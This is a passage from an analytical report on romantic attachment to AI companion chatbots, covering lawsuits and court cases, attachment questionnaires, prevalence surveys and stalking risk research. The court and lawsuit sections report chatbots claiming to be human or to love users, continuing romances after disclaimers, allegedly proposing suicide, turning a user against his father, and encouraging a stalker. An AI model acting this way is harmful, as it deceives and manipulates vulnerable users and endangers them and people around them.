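In January 2026, before any trial, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and, according to the Associated Press (2026), with families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had brought similar suits. They didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit. That period ended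 in April. The settlement did not establish how much the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, or whether he believed that the character loved him.

### Clinical reports

Doctors have published very little on patients with romantic delusions about a chatbot. The report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through one, so it concerns grief rather than romance. The chatbot cases from Treuer and Incze and from Aquilina both concern love for a human. The Chail judgment is therefore probably the most detailed psychiatric record of someone in love with a chatbot persona, and it exists only because Chail committed a crime.

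### What the cases have in common

All four people were vulnerable or under strain, but in different ways. Chail best fits the picture of an isolated user: his twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died and he had no settled work. Wongbandue lived with his wife, but his social life outside the family had shrunk to late-night Facebook messages. Gavalas worked alongside his father every day. Three of the four had some earlier illness or mental health difficulty, but Gavalas had none on record.

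Not every case involved long sessions either. Gavalas and Gemini exchanged nearly 5,000 messages between 25 August and his death, according to Daily Citizen's *Man Takes His Life After Forming Romantic Relationship With AI, Lawsuit Alleges* (2026). That is about 130 a day. Chail talked to Sarai at length for much of December. But a cap on daily use would not have helped Wongbandue.

The speed of these cases is more striking. Chail knew Sarai for just over three weeks. Gavalas died less than two months after he first used the voice mode, and Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes the complaint's description of a "four-day descent" at the end. These cases don't fit well with the argument that attachment does its damage slowly, through many innocuous messages, though that may be true of neglected friends and lost sleep. Single messages were alarming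 enough for a reviewer to see that something was wrong.

In three of the cases the chatbot claimed to be real, but in different senses. Billie claimed to be a human with a flat in New York, which a visit would have disproved. Sarai admitted to being a robot and claimed only that the love was real, which its user had no way to check. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas about an inner life, which he couldn't check, and a storage site, which he could. His lawyer argues that the real addresses strengthened his belief, since finding an empty lot might have made him doubt the story. Checking a chatbot's claims protects a user less when some of them are true.

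The companies in all three cases could cite some disclosure: Meta's label, Sarai's "robot" reply, and Gemini's reminders. But the chatbots then continued the romance. This suggests that a disclosure does little when the persona contradicts it a moment later, though we can't tell from these cases how well a consistent disclosure would have worked.

Several cases also include a plan to be together, which may be the most dangerous feature they share. People ordinarily want to be near someone they love, and two people who are apart can usually arrange to meet. A user who tries to be physically together with a chatbot has no safe way to do it. Wongbandue set out for a flat that wasn't Billie's, Gavalas allegedly went looking for a body for Gemini, and both Gavalas and Chail came to expect a union after death. The idea sometimes came from the user and sometimes from the chatbot. Chail raised it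 himself and Sarai agreed. Billie offered to come to New Jersey, but Wongbandue suggested the trip to New York. According to the complaint, Gemini proposed both the body and the death.

Two of the four were also a danger to other people. The Portuguese man with erotomania decided on his own that the café owner was his enemy. Gavalas may have got his enemies from Gemini, which told him in the transcripts that his father couldn't be trusted and called Google's chief executive "the architect of your pain".

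### Why they can't show cause or frequency

Like the published cases of erotomania, these four cases became known because they ended badly. Someone who fell in love with a chatbot and then got bored, or who neglected a marriage until it quietly ended, would not attract a lawyer or a reporter, so the four cases can't be used to estimate how often such love does harm.

The shared features are hard to interpret for the same reason. Even if three in four people who died after such a romance had been lonely, that would point to loneliness as a danger only if a smaller share of all users in love with a chatbot were lonely, and many people take up companions because they are lonely. Some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees also hinted at hoping for a union beyond the screen, so even that hope isn't unique to people who came to harm.

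It is also hard to establish what the chatbots caused, because each case has other possible explanations. Chail had a plan, a weapon and a developing psychosis before he began talking to Sarai. Gavalas's marriage was ending, and Setzer was already unwell. The chatbot's role is clearest in Wongbandue's case, because he would have had no reason to catch that train if Billie hadn't claimed to live in New York. But his fall was an accident, and his confusion had another cause.

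The evidence also comes from people with a stake in it. Joel Gavalas found chat logs on his son's computer that ran to about 2,000 printed pages. The complaint quotes passages that hurt Google but doesn't include the full transcripts, and Google's statement mentions only the disclaimers and the hotline. Neither gives a good idea of what Gemini usually wrote to his son.

Selecting cases by their outcome can also hide benefits. Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live, but this is on record only because he went to Windsor anyway. If a companion had persuaded another user to stay at home, there would have been no arrest, and no judge would have read the chat.

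## Questionnaires and surveys of attachment

Surveys put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom will never appear in a court case or a psychiatric case report about a chatbot. But the answers depend heavily on the wording, and many of the questions come from older research on people's relationships with television hosts, celebrities, human partners and pets.

### From television hosts to celebrity worship

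In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial interaction" for the way radio and television audiences respond to performers. A host looks into the camera, chats, and pauses as if for a reply. Viewers react a little as they would in a conversation, although the host can't see or hear them. One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which a woman spoke to each listener as if he were her sweetheart.

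Parasocial interaction lasts only as long as the programme, while a parasocial relationship continues afterwards, for instance when a viewer worries about a host's health or misses the host after the final episode. A viewer who talks back to a newsreader and soon forgets her has had the interaction without the relationship. Chatbots can also produce one without the other, as in Wongbandue's short exchange with Big sis Billie.

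Researchers have often confused parasocial interaction with parasocial relationships. The Parasocial Interaction Scale comes from a 1985 study of local television news viewers and has versions with 20, 15 and 8 items. Zsila, McCutcheon and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of celebrity worship*, used the 8-item version to measure the strength of a parasocial relationship, despite the scale's name. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, give this confusion as one of two reasons why parasocial theory fits chatbots badly.

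Research on fans produced a more elaborate questionnaire, the Celebrity Attitude Scale. Respondents think of their favourite celebrity and rate 23 statements, covering three levels of devotion, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten statements are "entertainment-social", such as "My friends and I like to discuss what my favorite celebrity has done." Nine are "intense-personal", including one about having frequent unwanted thoughts about the celebrity. Four are "borderline-pathological", including one about being willing to do something illegal if the celebrity asked.

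The highest level is the most relevant to safety, but the scale measures it least reliably. For *Celebrity worship and cognitive skills revisited* (2021), McCutcheon, Zsila and Demetrovics gave the questionnaire to 1,763 Hungarian adults and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer items that are supposed to belong together. Researchers usually want a value of at least 0.7. The two lower levels reached 0.84 and 0.83, but the borderline-pathological level reached only 0.55. That level has only four items, and the average total score on them was 6.4 on a range from 4 to 20, so most people must have rejected nearly all of them.

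Zsila and colleagues tried to fix this with a seven-item version. They interviewed 2,028 Hungarians aged 18 to 64 and analysed responses from the 769 who named a valid favourite celebrity. They merged the two upper levels because they overlapped so much. They then grouped respondents statistically by their pattern of answers and looked for the total score that best identified the group who agreed with everything. A cut-off of 26 out of 35 identified 108 of the group's 119 members and wrongly included seven other people. On this definition, 4.5% of Hungarian adults and 8.5% of those under 35 were "celebrity worshipers". These worshipers reported somewhat more depression, anxiety and stress than other fans.

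Such a cut-off separates very keen fans from the rest, but it doesn't mark the point where devotion becomes an illness. No clinician examined the respondents. Someone who strongly agrees with the three harmless items, such as enjoying news about the celebrity, gets 15 points and needs only 11 more from the four serious items. That is an average of 2.75 per item, slightly below "uncertain or neutral". A sociable fan with no firm opinion about having a special bond could therefore count as a worshipper. A similar cut-off for AI companions would have the same problem.

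### Whether "parasocial" fits a partner that replies

Rupprechter and colleagues also object, as Grohol does, that chatbots answer. They add that a chatbot replies more dependably than most friends do. Yet Horton and Wohl also wrote about an illusion of mutuality, the audience's sense that the performer cares about them in return. Rupprechter and colleagues think this part of the theory still applies, because a chatbot arguably has no self to disclose and no emotional intent. They compare the experience to virtual reality, which can feel real to people who know that it isn't. On this view, "parasocial" may still describe the user's feelings, even though it misdescribes the conversation. Some researchers keep the word for that reason or out of habit. *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, a survey of 598 users in 64 countries, measured "parasocial attachment"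 and found it stronger in people who saw their chatbot as more human-like.

The choice of questions matters more than the choice of term for the attachment. One item in the seven-item celebrity scale is about sharing a special bond that words can't describe. Agreement from a fan who has never met the celebrity suggests that the fan is imagining much of the bond, but for someone who has talked to a persona every night for a year, the item may be a fair description. Another item, about feeling compelled to learn the celebrity's personal habits, makes little sense for a persona that will describe its habits whenever the user asks. Fan questionnaires also have no item about receiving jealous messages, which an AI companion may send.

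### Scales made for AI

Several teams have adapted questionnaires from attachment research, which was designed for relationships where both sides respond. Psychologists describe a person's attachment style on two dimensions. Attachment anxiety means worrying about abandonment and needing a lot of reassurance, while attachment avoidance means being uncomfortable with closeness and keeping a distance.

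In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) applied both dimensions to chatbots. They first asked 56 Chinese adults whether AI served the functions of an attachment figure, and reported that 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% as a secure base. Participants counted as using AI as a safe haven if they chose it on either of two items, one of which was about advice. Three quarters would count on AI for advice, but only 20% wanted it with them when they were upset. The secure-base figure looks like an error, because the paper also reports that 16% would want to tell AI their good news first and 39% could always count on it, and those two groups together can't exceed 55%.

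Yang and Oshio then tested 20 statements on 63 people and kept the seven that fell into two clear groups. These seven make up the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, and respondents rate each from 1 to 7. Four measure anxiety, such as "I often ask AI to express intimacy and commitment to me", and three measure avoidance, such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI." The researchers dropped statements about worrying that one might become dependent on AI because those fit neither group, which was statistically reasonable but removed the items most closely related to harm.

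In a further sample of 242 people, answers again fell into two dimensions. The average anxiety score was 2.3 out of 7, so most people disagreed with the anxiety statements. People who were more anxious towards AI tended to have lower self-esteem, but anxiety towards AI was only weakly correlated with anxiety towards other people (0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation). It was almost unrelated to how often someone used AI, which supports the view that attachment and heavy use are different. The participants were ordinary AI users, mostly women, with an average age of 24, and did not need to have an AI partner to take part. It is still unclear how well the scale works for people who do have one.

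Cheng and colleagues developed a longer questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, using samples of 531 and 375 people. Its 15 items cover emotional support, separation distress and secure base, which are close to the behaviours psychologists use to recognise attachment. The distress people report on a questionnaire may differ from what they feel when contact stops, and experiments can test whether it does.

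Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed another 15-item scale, also called the AI Attachment Scale, in five studies with 1,259 people, according to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*. Its dimensions are emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard (treating AI with respect or moral consideration). Social substitution is nearer to neglect of other people than to attachment, and someone can be polite to a chatbot on principle without being attached to it. Because the two scales share a name, two papers reporting high scores on "the AI Attachment Scale" could be describing quite different people.

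Other researchers combine use and feeling in one score. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Its seven-item measure of "chatbot intensity" includes minutes per day, whether chatting is part of the user's routine, and whether the user would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. The last item drew the most agreement, averaging 5 out of 7, but it is weak evidence of attachment, since most people would also be sorry if their favourite café closed. The researchers considered scoring behaviour and attitude separately but kept a single score because the two correlated at 0.88. Heavy use and fondness evidently go together among Character.AI users, even though frequency of use and anxious attachment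 did not in Yang and Oshio's sample.

### What a high score can mean

A woman who answers 6 out of 7 on all four anxiety items of Yang and Oshio's scale is about three standard deviations above their average. Her score would be unusually high in almost any group of AI users.

Two users can both report that they often ask an AI companion for affection and feel that they need it, even if their lives are very different. One might be content. She tells her persona about her day every evening, asks it to say something loving, and goes to bed. She knows it is software, sees her daughter on Sundays, and has paid for the app for two years without regretting it. The other might ask the persona forty times a night whether it still loves her, call in sick because she hasn't slept, and hide the bills from her family. A researcher could tell them apart only by asking about sleep, work, money, other people,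 and whether they have tried to cut down.

The same scale could miss some of the most serious cases. One of its anxiety items is about wishing the AI's feelings were as strong as the user's own. De Clérambault's patients were sure that the other person loved them more than they loved in return. A user with that conviction about a persona would disagree with the item and get a lower anxiety score. The persona's manner also affects the score, because a user whose companion professes love in every message seldom has to ask for more.

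Adding questions about problems helps only if researchers keep them separate from questions about closeness. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) measures "problematic emotional dependence" with six items. Difficulty cutting down and continuing despite harm clearly belong among them, but feeling understood by the companion, which is also included, might just mean that the conversation went well. One of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, so a finding that attachment predicts addiction would be partly true by definition.

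*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes measuring how well a person adapts when a particular AI relationship changes. Many people would grieve for a while if a persona disappeared, but the editorial's hypothesis is that an inability to adapt to changes in that one relationship predicts lasting distress better than the strength of the bond or general dependence on AI does. This measure, so far only a proposal, would suit the contented woman above, who might score high on attachment and still cope well with losing the app.

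### How common attachment is

Published figures run from about 6% to more than a third, mostly because the surveys asked about different things.

Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports the lowest figure. In its November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, 6.4% said they had at some point felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. That includes friendly feelings and feelings that lasted only a week, so the share with a lasting romantic attachment was presumably smaller, unless many people were too embarrassed to say yes.

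Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American internet users turn to AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of all adult internet users. The 27% is a broad group, and many in it probably wouldn't say they had an AI companion. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* adds that 67% of the group had used the chatbot for health and lifestyle advice and 41% for financial advice.

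The largest survey, published in the journal *Technology in Society* in 2026, covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that at least a third of the participants showed one or more attachment-related behaviours. According to osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds*, 60% used polite language with chatbots and 35% missed them after a time without contact. Politeness is very weak evidence of a bond. Missing a chatbot is better evidence, as is the finding that 21% named one as their first choice for sharing secrets. Among users of social chatbots such as Replika, 48% reported feelings of friendship.

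None of these is an estimate of romantic attachment as a lasting bond with a companion the user treats as a partner. Samples of companion users get closer, but their results depend on where the researchers recruited, because people who join a fan community for companion apps are more likely to have a partner on one. Liu, Shih and colleagues recruited 666 Chinese adults through online communities for companion users, and 34% gave role interaction or a virtual romantic partner as their main purpose. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, recruited 404 regular users of companion chatbots through a general research platform. Only 12% of the reasons they gave for starting were about companionship, well behind entertainment and curiosity about the technology.

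Users' feelings also seem to be mild on average. PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes a survey in which most users reported little intimacy with their chatbots. Singapore Management University reports that Andree Hartanto, a psychologist there, found few relevant studies in a review of the research on romantic AI companionship.

People may also under-report companionship, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a finding that 92.9% of participants behaved companionably in their chat logs, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The source appears to be the Character.AI study. Its questionnaire let people choose only one primary use, so someone who mainly wanted entertainment but also confided in a character would not have picked companionship. The logs came from the 237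 participants who agreed to donate them, who were more likely to be single and disclosed more about themselves than the others. The two percentages therefore can't be used to measure under-reporting.

### Who becomes attached

The obvious guess is that lonely people become attached because they have nobody else. Surveys support this only in part.

In the four-country survey, people with larger social networks were more attached to chatbots, which the researchers had not expected. The best predictor of attachment was how much emotional support people felt they got. Many valued a sense of privacy (68%) and being able to talk without judgement (57%), and someone with plenty of friends might still want both when talking about something like an affair.

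*Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users in two age groups, 18 to 24 and 48 to 54. Lonelier people and those with more attachment anxiety were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. But the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.15, and the link with loneliness appeared to hold only for the younger group. Neither trait predicted how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they took from them.

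The evidence linking attachment anxiety to AI attachment is stronger than the evidence for loneliness. Cheng and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in attachment anxiety was associated with an increase of 0.44 in attachment to AI, while the same increase in avoidance was associated with a decrease of 0.53. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey that linked anxiety to problems such as failed attempts to cut down. According to a later PsyPost article on the same work, anxious people reported more problematic use partly because they were more attached to the AI, especially if they saw it as human-like. This fits the theory well, since anxious people want frequent reassurance and a chatbot can provide it whenever they ask.

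Seeing the chatbot as human-like is the most consistent predictor. It was the strongest predictor in Cheng and colleagues' study and a strong one in *It's her!*, and it was associated with problematic dependence among the Chinese companion users. But attachment could produce this perception as easily as result from it, because someone who has fallen for a persona will naturally describe it as warm, understanding and almost human.

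The Character.AI study instead examined the well-being of attached users. Stanford University (2026) reports that intense chatbot use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots. This doesn't contradict the four-country survey, because sociable people may become attached more readily and isolated people may fare worse when they do. The two surveys also sampled very different users.

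Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes likewise found that time spent chatting did not directly predict loneliness once they accounted for other factors, including personality, social network size and problematic use. They grouped the 404 users into seven profiles based on their answers and found that users with similar habits could have very different outcomes. Some had gained social confidence, while others were at risk of withdrawing further. A safety team that flagged accounts by hours of use alone would flag users in both groups.

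### Whether it is attachment at all

Researchers may not have measured attachment to AI, according to a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes how a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared what 12 original studies of robots and chatbots had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. To count as attachment, a bond had to show all four behaviours that psychologists use to recognise it. To count as addiction, use had to involve loss of control, crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm. The 12 studies demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

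De Freitas, by contrast, sees all four attachment behaviours in users of AI companions. The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. Researchers can easily find one interviewee who seeks comfort and another who is miserable when the app is down. To establish attachment in the strict sense, a study would need to find all four behaviours in the same person towards the same companion, and preferably observe them rather than rely on a questionnaire. Looser methods easily inflate the numbers. In Yang and Oshio's pilot study, counting on AI for advice was enough to make it a "safe haven".

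The review's original search records did not survive, so the researchers had to reconstruct their set of studies, and they don't present it as exhaustive. The review covers robots as well as software, and we can learn little about someone in love with a Replika persona from studies of an animal-shaped care robot. It also includes no studies from after 2025. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reached a similar view of the evidence from a larger collection of studies. Yan rated 16 of 22 empirical studies on engagement with and dependence on conversational AI as weaker evidence and six as moderate. But the search records for that synthesis are also incomplete, and Yan did all the rating alone.

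Failing to demonstrate attachment doesn't show that it doesn't exist. The people Chen and Hiniker interviewed clearly described something that mattered to them, and some of it looked a lot like attachment. The review gives good reason to distrust headlines about millions of attached or addicted users, but less reason to doubt a particular user who says they are in love.

### Loneliness and use: which comes first

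Nearly all of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answers once. If lonely people turn out to use companions more, a single survey can't show why. Loneliness may lead people to companions, or companions may make people lonelier by taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends. Or something else may cause both, such as a divorce, a move to a new city, or depression. A survey of Jonathan Gavalas in September 2025 would have recorded his failing marriage and his strong attachment to Gemini, but not that the marriage had been failing for months before he tried the voice mode.

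Statistical adjustment can account only for causes that the researchers measured. Liu, Shih and colleagues tested whether a companion's human-likeness satisfies psychological needs, which then leads to dependence. Their data fit that sequence, but the researchers say the study's design can't establish the order. A user who is already dependent might instead come to see the companion as more human and more satisfying.

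In the Character.AI study, users who were more willing to share sensitive information with chatbots tended to have lower well-being, although disclosure usually does people good in human relationships. Stanford University reports that the researchers suspect this is because chatbots can't share experiences of their own in return and may respond badly to emotional topics. But *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* lists bereavement, abuse, trauma and suicidal thoughts among the topics of the more revealing messages in the donated chats. People who disclose such things are likely to be unhappy before they open the app, which could also explain their lower well-being.

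Surveys of current users also leave out people who have stopped using companions. Suppose that 100 lonely people start using one. Over a year, 60 of them become less lonely, partly because they have practised conversation with it, and delete the app. The other 40 stay lonely and keep using it. A survey of users at the end of the year would include only those 40, so companion use would appear to be linked to loneliness even though it helped most of the people who tried it. Such surveys can also understate harm, if the people harmed most are the ones who left.

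Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence than a single survey because researchers can see which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that use seemed to make them lonelier over time. If so, a lonely user could get caught in a loop. However, the study can't rule out an outside cause that acts in stages. A man whose marriage is slowly breaking down might turn to a chatbot in spring and be lonelier by autumn, but he might have been just as lonely without it.

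## What stalking research adds

Questionnaires about attachment to AI mostly cover the user's own feelings and habits, whereas stalking researchers have studied danger to other people for decades. Stalking is repeated unwanted pursuit or intrusion that frightens or distresses its target. US surveys cited in *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)* (Coupland, Storey and colleagues, 2022) suggest that 7% to 25% of women and 2% to 8% of men experience it at some point. About half of victims once had an intimate relationship with the stalker, according to *Intimate Partner Stalking/Pursuit* (Creamer and Hand, 2021).

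### Five motives

In 1999, the Australian psychiatrist Paul Mullen and colleagues classified stalkers by what they want. A *rejected* stalker pursues a former partner to win them back, punish them, or both. An *intimacy seeker* wants a loving relationship with a stranger or slight acquaintance and may believe it already exists, as patients with erotomania do. An *incompetent suitor* wants a date or sex and ignores or misreads the other person's lack of interest. A *resentful* stalker feels wronged and wants to frighten someone in return. A *predatory* stalker watches a victim to prepare for an attack, usually sexual.

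A psychologist quoted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes two of these motives more sympathetically. Some people have lost a relationship and "can't bear the grief", while others "fairly innocently just want a relationship" but lack the social skills to seek one in an acceptable way.

Motive matters because the same behaviour can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a woman finds flowers on her doorstep every morning. If the sender is her former husband, violence is the main worry, because Creamer and Hand report that people who stalk former partners are significantly more violent than people who stalk strangers. Alan Underwood, a clinical psychologist at the UK's National Stalking Clinic, co-wrote a briefing on stalking for the prison and probation service. Its estimate, reproduced by the office of Hampshire's police and crime commissioner, is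 that half of rejected stalkers who threaten violence act on the threat.

An intimacy seeker may keep sending flowers for years. A court order means little to someone who thinks the relationship is real, so psychiatric treatment is often more useful than punishment. An incompetent suitor will often stop after a firm warning, but may then start sending flowers to someone else. Resentful stalkers tend to threaten more often than they attack. Predatory stalkers may give no warning, so a short pursuit doesn't mean the danger is low.

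### Two instruments for judging risk

Assessors mainly use two instruments designed for stalking, the Stalking Risk Profile and the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM). Both rely on structured professional judgement, in which a trained assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then forms an overall view rather than adding up a score.

Mullen co-wrote the Stalking Risk Profile, which appeared in 2009 and builds on his classification. The assessor identifies the stalker's motive and then considers the factors that matter for that motive. The assessor also judges several risks separately: violence, persistence, a return to stalking after it has stopped, and damage to the stalker's own life, such as losing a job. An intimacy seeker might therefore be at high risk of persisting but low risk of violence.

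The SAM uses one list for everyone. Coupland and colleagues set out its 30 factors in three domains:

| Nature of the stalking | Perpetrator | Victim's vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates about the victim | Angry | Inconsistent behaviour towards the perpetrator |
| Communicates with the victim | Obsessed | Inconsistent attitude towards the perpetrator |
| Approaches the victim | Irrational | Inadequate access to resources |
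| Direct contact with the victim | Unrepentant | Unsafe living situation |
| Intimidates the victim | Antisocial lifestyle | Problems caring for dependants |
| Threatens the victim | Intimate relationship problems | Intimate relationship problems |
| Physically violent towards the victim | Other relationship problems | Other relationship problems |
| Stalking is persistent | Distressed | Distressed |
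| Stalking is escalating | Substance use problems | Substance use problems |
| Breaches of supervision | Employment and financial problems | Employment and financial problems |

The assessor rates whether each factor is present now and whether it was in the past, then explains why this person stalks. The assessor next describes what might plausibly happen and writes a plan covering monitoring, treatment, supervision and the victim's safety. The overall ratings are made only at the end, when the assessor rates, for instance, the risk that the stalking will continue as low, moderate or high.

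### How well the SAM predicts

Coupland and colleagues tested the SAM on 100 people who had committed stalking-related offences and attended a forensic clinic in British Columbia. Trained graduate students used their files to rate them, without knowing what they did later. A police analyst who hadn't seen the ratings then searched the records for new offences over a median of 13.5 years. The analyst found new stalking by 45 of the 100. Six of them were convicted, 18 were charged, and the other 21 were only investigated by police.

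For the test, the researchers added up the factors and divided the sample into five groups by total score. Each step up was associated with a 73% higher rate of new stalking over the first five years and a 36% higher rate over twenty. If the increase is the same at every step, the top fifth reoffended at about nine times the rate of the bottom fifth over five years, and a little over three times over twenty. These figures are rough because the sample had only 100 people, and the 73% could plausibly be anything from 30% to 129%.

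The assessors' overall ratings did not predict new stalking, which is a problem because a court or police force would normally act on them. The ratings for risk of continued stalking and case priority barely correlated with the total scores (0.05 and 0.08), though the rating for risk of serious physical harm correlated at 0.25. Coupland and colleagues suggest that clinic staff may have managed the people in their care well enough to prevent some of them from reoffending, which would make correct warnings look like false alarms. That may be part of the explanation, but the total score still predicted new stalking among people receiving the same care.

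Earlier results were mixed. A New York study of 89 offenders also found that the total score predicted new stalking but the overall ratings didn't. In an Australian study of 131 people, however, those whom assessors rated as high risk were five to nine times more likely to stalk the same victim again.

None of this shows that the SAM can predict serious violence. Of the 45 people in British Columbia who stalked again, only two seriously harmed a victim or tried to, which is too few to test whether it can.

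### Predicting who will stalk a celebrity

Celebrity stalking may be a closer comparison for AI companions than the stalking of former partners, because it also grows out of a bond with someone the stalker may never have met. In *Predicting the stalking of celebrities from measures of persistent pursuit and threat*, Wong, McCutcheon and colleagues (2023) surveyed 596 students at three universities in Idaho and Georgia. The students reported how often, since the age of 16, they had done any of 18 things to a celebrity, such as following them in public, expressing sexual interest or trespassing on their property. They also completed the Celebrity Attitude Scale and measures of anger, boredom and childhood attachment to parents.

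The students also read 11 short scenarios about a fan's behaviour and rated how appropriate it was. Four scenarios involved threatening behaviour, such as a vague warning that something bad would happen to the celebrity. Tolerance of these threats was the best predictor of what students had done themselves, with a correlation of 0.37. The paper's abstract describes the students who scored high here as having "threatened to harm" celebrities, but the scale only measures how appropriate they found a fictional fan's threats.

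The abstract also says that students who pursued celebrities persistently were more likely to stalk them. Here again the study measured attitudes, in this case tolerance of persistent pursuit. In the full analysis, which controlled for their other answers, students who were more tolerant of pursuit reported slightly *less* stalking. Tolerance of pursuit and tolerance of threats were so closely correlated (0.76) that the separate effect of either is hard to interpret.

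Together, the measures explained 22.4% of the variance in the students' reported behaviour. Scores could range from 18 to 90 and had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Guessing the average for every student would give a typical error of 3.8 points, and using the measures to predict each score would reduce that to about 3.3.

Few of the students were stalkers in the sense the police would recognise. About 64% had done none of the 18 things, which gave them the minimum score of 18. The whole sample averaged 19.2, so the remaining students must have averaged about 3.4 points above the minimum. Doing just one of the things "frequently" would add four points.

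Students who were more absorbed in a celebrity, and more relaxed about threats, tended to report somewhat more intrusive behaviour. This group-level finding can't be used to identify which student is dangerous. Because the survey was done only once, it also can't establish whether the attitudes came before the behaviour. Someone who has waited outside a singer's hotel has a reason to decide afterwards that this is acceptable.

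The evidence on attachment style is weaker still. People who are anxious about abandonment tend to become more attached to AI, so it would be useful to know whether they are also more likely to stalk. Wong and colleagues found no link between insecure childhood attachment and celebrity stalking. Creamer and Hand found that anxious people were more likely to have pursued a partner or former partner, but they studied 58 students in Glasgow and counted anyone who had ever done any of 17 mostly mild acts. They also classified every participant as either anxious or avoidant, so they had no secure group for comparison. This evidence does not justify treating an anxious companion user as a potential stalker.

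### Who the target could be

If Kirk and colleagues are right that current systems aren't conscious, a persona can't be frightened, so a user who sends it 500 messages a day isn't stalking it in the sense that matters here. The danger to others depends on whether the user's love or anger turns towards a human being.

Company staff could be targets. A user who thinks that a company has imprisoned or altered their partner has a grievance, like a resentful stalker, and can find the company's offices and the names of its executives. Gemini blamed Google's chief executive for Jonathan Gavalas's pain. Tangermann's *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself Because Assassins Are Coming* describes a man who picked up a hammer after Grok, xAI's chatbot, told him that xAI had hired a company to watch him. He later said, "I could have hurt somebody." The article doesn't describe a romance, so the case is evidence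 only that a chatbot can make someone afraid of people who supposedly work for its maker.

The target could also be a real person whose face, voice or name is used for a persona. Sewell Setzer's chatbot was modelled on a television character, and a user who fell in love with such a persona might go looking for the actor. There don't seem to be any reported cases of this, but it is plausible. The retired cook in Hungary became deluded after months of private messages from someone posing as a musician, and a celebrity persona can send such messages to any number of fans. A real actor could also reject the user, which an affectionate persona rarely does.

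Relatives are easier to reach than either. A husband may see his wife as the obstacle to his happiness if she wants him to delete the app, and the chatbot may encourage that view, as Gemini did when it told Gavalas that his father couldn't be trusted. There is no report that Gavalas harmed his father. An attack on someone in the same household would usually count as domestic violence, so a tool designed to assess stalking risk might not be the right one to use.

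Finally, the target could be someone the user was fixated on before the chatbot became involved. Here the user isn't necessarily in love with the chatbot, which may serve as a confidant, an adviser or a tool. This is by far the best-documented possibility.

### Brett Dadig

Dadig, a 31-year-old from a Pittsburgh suburb, recorded a podcast, much of it about wanting to find a wife. In December 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania announced a 14-count indictment against him (*Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025). According to the indictment, he relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms, then harassed and threatened them. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, tried to get them fired, and published their names and locations. He talked about breaking their jaws and called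 himself "God's assassin". Two women obtained protection orders, which he violated. When gyms in one city banned him, he moved on to another city.

Landymore, in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Violent Stalker, Court Documents Allege*, reports that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". When he asked about his future wife, it allegedly suggested that he would meet her at a gym. It also allegedly encouraged him to continue the podcast, saying that his "haters" would bring in money and were making his voice stronger.

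Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026. The prosecutors' announcement, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), says he was romantically interested in many of his 11 victims, who came from five states. He faced up to 55 years in prison. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

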